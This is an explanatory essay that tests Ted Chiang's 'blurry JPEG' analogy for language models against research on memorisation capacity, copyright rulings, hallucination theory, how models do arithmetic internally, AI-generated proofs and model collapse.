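Chiang assumed a compression ratio of a hundred to one. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can actually hold. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. The number of bits memorized is

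bits in the data − log₂(1/P(data | model)),

where the second term is the length of the data once the trained model helps to encode it. As the researchers added data, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Estimates vary with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range in earlier work at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 from a similar test on random labels. A figure of 3.6 is adequate for a rough comparison. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it could have stored about two bits per token. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an example from Morris and colleagues, could have stored one bit for every 520 tokens. A token is about four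 characters, or 32 bits, so Chiang's server would have kept about a third of a bit per token. On these figures, he overstated the compression for GPT-3 and greatly understated it for some later models. However, the capacity tests used models of at most about seven million parameters, so applying their results to models this large is a long extrapolation.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text, which does have patterns, memorize particular passages until they reach capacity. As the amount of text grows beyond that point, the models store less about individual passages and more about general patterns. This is close to what Chiang described, except that his server stores only regularities from the start.

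In *AI as a Compression Problem*, the blogger dkg calculated that 100 billion 16-bit parameters take up as much space as half a million losslessly compressed copies of *Moby-Dick*. At 3.6 usable bits per parameter, a model of that size could hold a little over 100,000 copies, with no capacity left for grammar.

### The argument in court

Chiang suggested that blurriness might help content mills avoid copyright infringement. Lawyers for authors and musicians have since used the same comparison to argue the opposite, because a JPEG of a photograph is still a copy of it.

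Alex Reisner made this case to a wide audience in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* in January 2026, days after Ahmed and colleagues released their results. OpenAI had told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Reisner argued that the new results disproved such statements, and that "lossy compression" describes the technology better than "learning". He went further than the evidence when he called a model essentially a huge database of contexts and the tokens likely to follow them. Such a database should have produced *Sandman Slim* as easily as *Harry Potter*, but *Sandman Slim* was harder to extract.

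The argument had already reached an American court in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit brought by authors. At a hearing in May 2025, a lawyer explaining the view of the plaintiffs' expert compared training to lossy compression, in which you put a giant file into a ZIP and "lose some of the contents", though ZIP compression is lossless. The lawyer concluded that the model just repeats its training data, so the use of the books was not transformative. Whether a use is transformative is important in American fair use law. The judge disagreed with the lawyer. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the court considered the training transformative because no copies of the books appeared in the outputs. Anthropic later agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over the pirated copies it had trained on.

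The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, quotes that hearing and names both Reisner and Chiang. He calls the label "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". Computer scientists use "compression" for any process that finds a compact representation, but most people think of MP3s and JPEGs, which they treat as equivalent to the originals. Those formats also use fixed rules to discard the same kinds of detail from every file. Nobody can use such rules to predict which books a model will memorize, so finding one book in a model doesn't show that it contains the others. The measurements support Sag on this point, which is the best objection to the JPEG comparison in Chiang's title.

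European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of protected works. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, which had shown that ChatGPT could output song lyrics after simple prompts. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), holds that memorizing a text in a model reproduces it in the legal sense, because the model physically fixes the work and people can indirectly make it perceptible again. The court compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files, according to The Atlantic. A week earlier the English High Court had rejected Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that the English court found that the model's parameters do not store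 the protected pictures.

The Munich court repeated its view on 31 July 2026, in a case about six songs and the music generator Suno, and again compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files. Getting a disputed output took between 4 and 176 identical prompts, and the court accepted that not all models memorize their training data. The judgment is not final, according to PPC Land, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI ruling was under appeal in August. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the 2025 study of 200 books and has represented Meta and Stability AI, told The Atlantic he was not sure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for making a copy on request. No experiment seems likely to decide between those descriptions, but the studies can measure how much of a given book a given model reproduces, which may matter more to its author.

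### Why a full memory makes confident mistakes

Chiang's explanation of hallucinations also depends on limited space, but a program with gaps in its memory could simply leave them blank.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain why it might not. They consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as phone numbers, which a model can only memorize. The true statements are scattered among a far larger number of plausible false ones. For each statement, the model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is one of the facts it learned. Guo and Li prove that the memory needed for each fact is at least

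KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of facts that get confidence x, and Q(x) is the share of non-facts that get it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model treats facts and non-facts alike, and grows as it separates them more cleanly.

If a model is certain of every fact but also of a share ε of the non-facts, then P(1) = 1 and Q(1) = ε, so it needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. A model that accepts 1% of the non-facts needs about 6.6 bits per fact, and one that accepts 0.1% needs about 10. Each further tenfold reduction takes another 3.3 bits per fact. Even at 1%, if each true statement has a thousand plausible false alternatives, the model will be as sure of ten of them as it is of the truth.

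The model can save memory by forgetting some facts. With 4.6 bits per fact, it can either recognize every fact and accept about 4% of the non-facts, or accept only 1% of the non-facts and fail to recognize a fifth of the facts. Adjusting how cautiously the model answers only moves it between these options. To do better on both counts, it needs more memory for those facts.

Guo and Li also consider a model whose score depends on the probabilities it assigns, as in ordinary training. They find that the best use of its limited memory is to recall every fact and hallucinate some non-facts. The model gives every fact the same high confidence, and gives each non-fact either that same confidence or none at all. This would explain why hallucinations are as sharp as the copier's wrong numbers.

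They found the same tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger ones given extra training on made-up identification numbers and the ISBNs of real books. These are favorable cases for the theory, because a model can't work out an ISBN from other information. Much of what people ask chatbots about has more structure, and a model doesn't have to store a detail it can rebuild from a rule. So, contrary to what Chiang assumed, we can't use the amount of text discarded to predict how much of the output will be false.

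### Unseen facts, half-remembered facts and guessing

A model may also get a fact wrong because it never saw it. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate this from poor storage. They imagine N questions, each with K possible answers chosen at random. The model sees the answers to M of them and has B bits in which to store what it saw. Its overall error rate is then at least

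(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K).

The first term covers the questions the model saw, and the second covers those it never saw, where it can only guess. In the first term, δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate when each answer gets r bits of storage. It comes from rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of how much error is unavoidable when data must fit into a given number of bits.

With ten possible answers, storing a fact perfectly takes log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. If the model has seen 100 facts, it has only 1.6 bits for each, and the formula puts the error on them at 27.5% or more. If it instead stored 48 perfectly and guessed the other 52, it would get about 47 wrong. With enough facts, a good code can get close to 27.5%, so the model makes fewer errors by storing every fact imprecisely. The resulting mistakes about facts it has seen are compression artifacts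 in Chiang's sense.

Wang and colleagues looked for this in real language models by training them on made-up names paired with random labels. In Qwen3-8B, errors on facts the model had already seen rose as the researchers added more facts, and training more parameters to store them shifted the point where recall began to fail. This matches the predicted pattern, although the number of trainable parameters is only a stand-in for B in the formula.

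*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) attributes false answers to causes other than compression. Some facts follow no pattern, and a model that did not learn them in training could not supply them even with unlimited memory. The usual tests also reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 75% sure. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it launched ChatGPT.

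Guo and Li's model treats anything it didn't learn as false, which removes the problem of unseen facts, but some confident errors remain. So neither account is complete. Missing and badly stored facts explain why a model doesn't know the answer, and the scoring helps explain why it gives one anyway.

Recent test results suggest that the second part matters a great deal. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience and reports what it calls a hallucination rate:

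hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly.

The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates are false answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives 236 false answers and the one with a rate of 4% gives 16. But a model that answers 900 correctly and the other 100 falsely has a rate of 100%, while one that answers 500 correctly and has a rate of 30% gives more false answers, 150. A model that declines every question gets the best possible rate, 0%.

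Chiang wasn't sure that anyone could remove the fabrication and keep the paraphrase. The Gemini models still write fluently, so a model can paraphrase while inventing facts far less often than GPT-6.2 Astra does. Nobody has brought the rate to zero, though, and the figures don't show how many questions a cautious model declined but could have answered. The test also uses separate factual questions, whereas a long essay gives a model many more chances to include a wrong date, usually one that nobody asked for.

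### Having the original

Guo and Li note that the size of a model's memory stops being the limit once retrieval lets the model consult an outside source. The model can then take the facts from that source and supply only the wording, which is the separation Chiang wanted.

Search doesn't remove every error, because it may return a bad page or the model may misread a good one. Readers can at least check the source if they can see it. Wang and colleagues compare a long prompt to a second small memory, in which facts compete for the model's attention, and cite tests in which models got worse at picking out information as the text grew longer. Google's AI Overviews summarize search results, and PPC Land reported that in May 2026 the Munich court held Google directly liable for defamatory statements in them.

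At the end of his essay, Chiang grants that a language model might be a good solution for people who were about to lose the internet, if someone could keep it from fabricating, but he sees little use for one while the internet is still available. However, a model tends to be more reliable when it can look things up on the web. A model alone on a private server has only its parameters to draw on, so Guo and Li's result applies to it in full.

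## Tests of the claims about understanding and training on machine-written text

Chiang granted that the best way to compress a text is to understand it, but he doubted that lossy compression is equally good evidence of understanding. His doubt is easier to assess now that researchers have measured how well language models compress data and examined their internal computations as they add numbers.

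### Why good prediction is good compression

Arithmetic coding, the technique behind Hutter's formula, uses a model's predictions to encode text in a short file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the text "AIXI". The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1. The model gives A a 45% chance of coming first, so A gets the range from 0 to 0.45. It gives I a 60% chance of coming next, so "AI" gets 60% of that range, from 0.09 to 0.36. Each further letter narrows the range, and its final width is p, the probability that the model gives the whole text. Any number in the final range identifies the text, and writing one in binary takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the text.

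Delétang and colleagues tested the method on Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text. According to their abstract, it compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (A table in the same paper gives Chinchilla 48.0% and 21.0%, still better than both formats.) Chinchilla had probably not been trained on such images or recordings, so it had to infer their patterns from the earlier part of each 2,048-byte piece. Small models trained only on Wikipedia could not do this, and the images they processed came out about twice as large as the originals.

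These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and each test file was one gigabyte, so the total with the model included is about 14,000% of the original size. Without the model, Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary compressor LZMA2. At those rates, Chinchilla would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of text before the space it saved over LZMA2 made up for its own size. A model with 3.2 million parameters reached 17.7% with its own size included.

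The Hutter Prize counts the program's size too, but its one gigabyte of text is a harsh test for a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 5.6 terabytes. The model's 140 gigabytes is small by comparison. Chinchilla's results on images are better evidence that it does more than store text, because Wikipedia was part of its training text.

### Forgetting the right things

In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) agree with Chiang that training is lossy compression but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that models generalize because of what they discard. Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of two slightly different recordings of one song. Lossless copies may share almost no bits, while a format that drops what listeners can't hear makes the two files more alike. A system that keeps only the relevant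 features can likewise treat a new case like the old ones it resembles.

To measure this, Conklin and colleagues compare three things: the preceding text X, the following text Y, and the model's internal state Z while it reads. Their score is

optimality = I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z),

where I is again mutual information. A model scores well if most of what it retains about the text so far also helps with what comes next. In OLMo2 7B, an open model whose makers released copies from different stages of training, both quantities rose at first. Then the model began to shed information about the preceding text, and the ratio improved. A one-billion-parameter version never managed the second phase.

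Across 47 open models, the score correlated moderately with average results on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). The amount of information a model retained about the text that came next did not by itself predict its results (r = 0.08). A separate measure of how well a model's internal state distinguished answers people preferred from ones they rejected correlated more strongly than the score did (r = 0.76). Which information a model keeps therefore seems to matter at least as much as how economically it keeps it.

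The estimates come from 10,000 samples of web text, with no more than 512 tokens of context, and the main comparison uses single tokens. The score did not predict how well models follow instructions. Z is also what a model retains of the passage in front of it, whereas Chiang's server analogy is about what the parameters retain of the web. And a correlation among finished models can't show that better compression caused the better results. Still, Chiang's argument requires lossy compression to be a sign of shallowness, and in these models it was correlated with better results.

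### How a model adds

Chiang concluded from GPT-3's mistakes with long sums that it had not worked out the principles of arithmetic. Wrong answers are indirect evidence of how a model does arithmetic, but researchers can now examine the method directly, at least in small models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three models add numbers from 0 to 99 in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). Each model represented a number by its position on a line from small to large and on several circles, like the hands of clocks that go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. To add, the model in effect turns the hands. For 6 + 8, the hand on the circle of 10 ends at 4, so the answer could be 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the circle of 100 shows roughly which. When the researchers erased the circles and the line from a model's state, its performance suffered about as much as when they erased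 the entire state. They could not find the exact step that combines two numbers into their sum, and they say this may be one method among several.

One of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, uses its adding machinery for more than sums. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked it which month comes six months after August. It turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and turned 14 into February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, did the adding in every task the researchers tried. That is hard to explain as remembered word patterns. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* notes a weakness in the evidence. The researchers changed the model's answers by enlarging the circles to many times their natural size.

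Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied much the same models but concluded, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that they rely on shortcuts, a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to other patterns in the numbers, and each makes 158 slightly more likely. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule of this sort. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since a neuron that responds to a range of answers, or to a particular remainder, could be one small part of a clock.

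In all these experiments the answer was short enough for the model to produce in one step. Long sums are different, because a model writes the leftmost digit first, before it has dealt with the columns that decide whether to carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, examined Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. They found that it holds the carry as a continuous quantity, which for any column should be

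Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in 1.51 does no harm, but the same error in 0.99 can produce a carry that shouldn't be there. Qwen's mistakes clustered near such thresholds and were usually off by one.

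Chiang's phrase "a superficial approximation of the real thing" is partly right about this model. The model does approximate, but not superficially, because it approximates the quantity that a correct method needs. When the model wrote the wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could often read the right one from its internal state.

Finding a carry inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from a version of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, but could not reliably change the answer by changing them. Across 64 test pairs, one technique produced the answer expected from a switched carry in 12.5% of cases, and another never did. The techniques may be at fault, or the model may spread the calculation over many parts. Dalton knows of no study that has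 established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm, such as the one children learn at school.

Training seems to matter here. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on multiplication, in a suitable format, builds an explicit carry, and suggests that ordinary training text never forces a large model to do so. The leading models of 2025 also showed signs of improvising. *AI-rithmetic* found that GPT-5 was more accurate with numbers whose digit count was a multiple of three, apparently because it reads digits in groups of three. A person who had mastered long addition would not show this pattern. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program to do the sum and made few mistakes, most of which came from not using the program or miscopying its result.

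These studies find that models use both a general method and shortcuts for arithmetic. They reuse the same machinery across small sums, make a rough estimate of the carry in long ones, and also apply rules of thumb. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture outside arithmetic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out Texas and then Austin, while a more direct association also led to Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. Their tools gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so nobody knows how common such steps are.

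### New proofs

By autumn 2026, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to solve for decades. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

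That month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the links that connect a network with the smallest total weight. The method uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the network's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three described its main ideas as "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify it.

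These results refute the view that language models can only restate their sources, because a model can't paraphrase a proof that nobody has written. The computer check also rules out the possibility that the Yang–Mills proof merely sounds right. The proof did build on earlier human work, and the committee of experts that accepted it said OpenAI had not properly credited that work (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). Calling a new proof an interpolation between old ones would make the word apply to most of mathematics, since mathematicians also build on earlier work.

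Whether the models understand what they prove depends on what we mean by understanding. Chiang's essay uses a practical standard, that someone who has grasped arithmetic can solve problems that were not in the file. By that standard, AI systems now understand a good deal of mathematics, though the studies of addition show that skill at hard problems doesn't guarantee a reliable method for easy ones. If understanding also requires experience of the world, as Chiang's later essays suggest, neither successful proofs nor mistakes in addition could settle the question.

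### Photocopies of photocopies

Chiang also proposed a test: his analogy would no longer apply once models produced text as good as the text they learned from. He expected training on model-written text to work like photocopying a photocopy, with each copy worse than the last.

Training language models on machine-written text can degrade their output, an effect called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) further trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. They had it write continuations of the passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on those continuations, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model answered a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

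When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. If a phrase has a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a passage and the model writes a thousand passages, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The next model then has no example to learn from and will hardly ever use the phrase, so it is even less likely to appear in the training text for the model after that. Common phrases take its place. Each model also adds errors because it fits its training text imperfectly, and the next model learns those errors as if they were normal features of the language. Over many rounds, the output becomes narrower and then strange.

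Collapse depends on throwing the original away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the damage was much milder. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they worked out the error after n rounds. If e is the error after the first round, then

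replacing: n · e
adding: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · e.

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the first error in one case and at most 1.55 times in the other. The second figure never passes about 1.64, however many rounds there are, because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern. Keeping the original text protected those models, even though humans hadn't written it. It came from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

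The web is closer to the second case, since new pages don't usually replace old ones. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues show only that quality need not keep falling, which isn't enough to meet Chiang's test.

### What went into GPT-4

Chiang predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data. OpenAI has never published enough information to check this. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI mentions publicly available data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other companies, but declines to say how it assembled the dataset.

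According to the report, most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, and its main training finished in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Part of the prediction therefore does not apply, because there was no ChatGPT text to exclude. Output from GPT-3 was already online, and OpenAI may have filtered it, but nobody outside the company knows.

OpenAI used model-written text in the later stage of training, which shaped how GPT-4 answers users. This was the reverse of what Chiang expected. The company collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, and used GPT-4 to find made-up claims in its own answers and write corrected versions. The resulting pairs of answers helped train the system that scored GPT-4's answers. Model-written text thus served as examples of what to avoid as well as what to imitate, a possibility that the photocopy comparison leaves out.

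### Answers that can be checked

Laboratories now deliberately train models on large amounts of synthetic data, which is text written by models. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose main training mixture was 40% synthetic data. Much of that synthetic data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phi-4 nevertheless beat GPT-4o by 80.4% to 74.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 56.1% to 50.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

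On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. A small model can store few facts, and training on reasoning exercises doesn't supply them. So phi-4 passes Chiang's test in mathematics but fails it badly as a source of facts.

A model trained on machine-written answers can surpass the model that wrote them if a program checks each answer and keeps only the correct ones. Repeated photocopying can't restore what the first copy lost, because the photocopier has only the page in front of it, but a checker adds information. If a model gets a mathematics problem wrong nine times out of ten, picking out the one correct answer in ten supplies log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, of information that the model did not have. The checker gets this information by applying the rules of mathematics or, for programming problems, by running the code. Training on the chosen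 answers makes the model more likely to get the next problem right at the first attempt.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a model mathematics and programming problems, let it write out its reasoning, and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers, with no human solutions to imitate. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from a model trained this way, discarding wrong answers, and used them to train the final version.

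Olmo 3's training uses the same approach, and Dalton tested its effect. Copies of the model from three stages of training each wrote out their working for a set of sums, and every copy then answered using each copy's working in turn. All three were most accurate with the working written by the copy that had been trained on checked answers, so the two earlier copies did better with another model's text than with their own.

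Checking has limits. If a model never produces a right answer, the checker has nothing to keep, and a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. No program can mark a history essay the way it marks a sum. Laboratories often use another model as the judge in such cases, but that model also misses some kinds of errors.

Even plain rewriting of the training text can help, which is harder to reconcile with Chiang's photocopier analogy. In a 2025 technical report, the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 compared training ten times on the same passages with training once on each of ten rewrites. The model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA after training on the repeated originals and 28.9% after training on the rewrites. The rewrites contained no new facts, and the researchers checked them against the originals to keep errors out. Seeing a fact in several wordings apparently made it easier for the model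 to recall.

### The machine-written web

Most machine-written text on the web is not produced with this care. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The share of new articles that were mainly machine-written reached about half in November 2024 and stayed roughly level until the sample ended in May 2025.

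The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for both errors lowers a measured 50% to about 48%. The detector may miss more text from other models, or text that people have edited. The figure also covers only new articles, which are a small part of everything online, and leaves out sites that block Common Crawl.

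So Chiang was right to expect a flood of machine-written text, though counting articles can't show how many are worse than what people would have written instead. Graphite also found that people wrote 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search, so readers who search see less machine-written text than its share of new articles suggests. Laboratories can filter their training data too, and they still have archives of the web from before November 2022, but those archives don't cover anything that has happened since.
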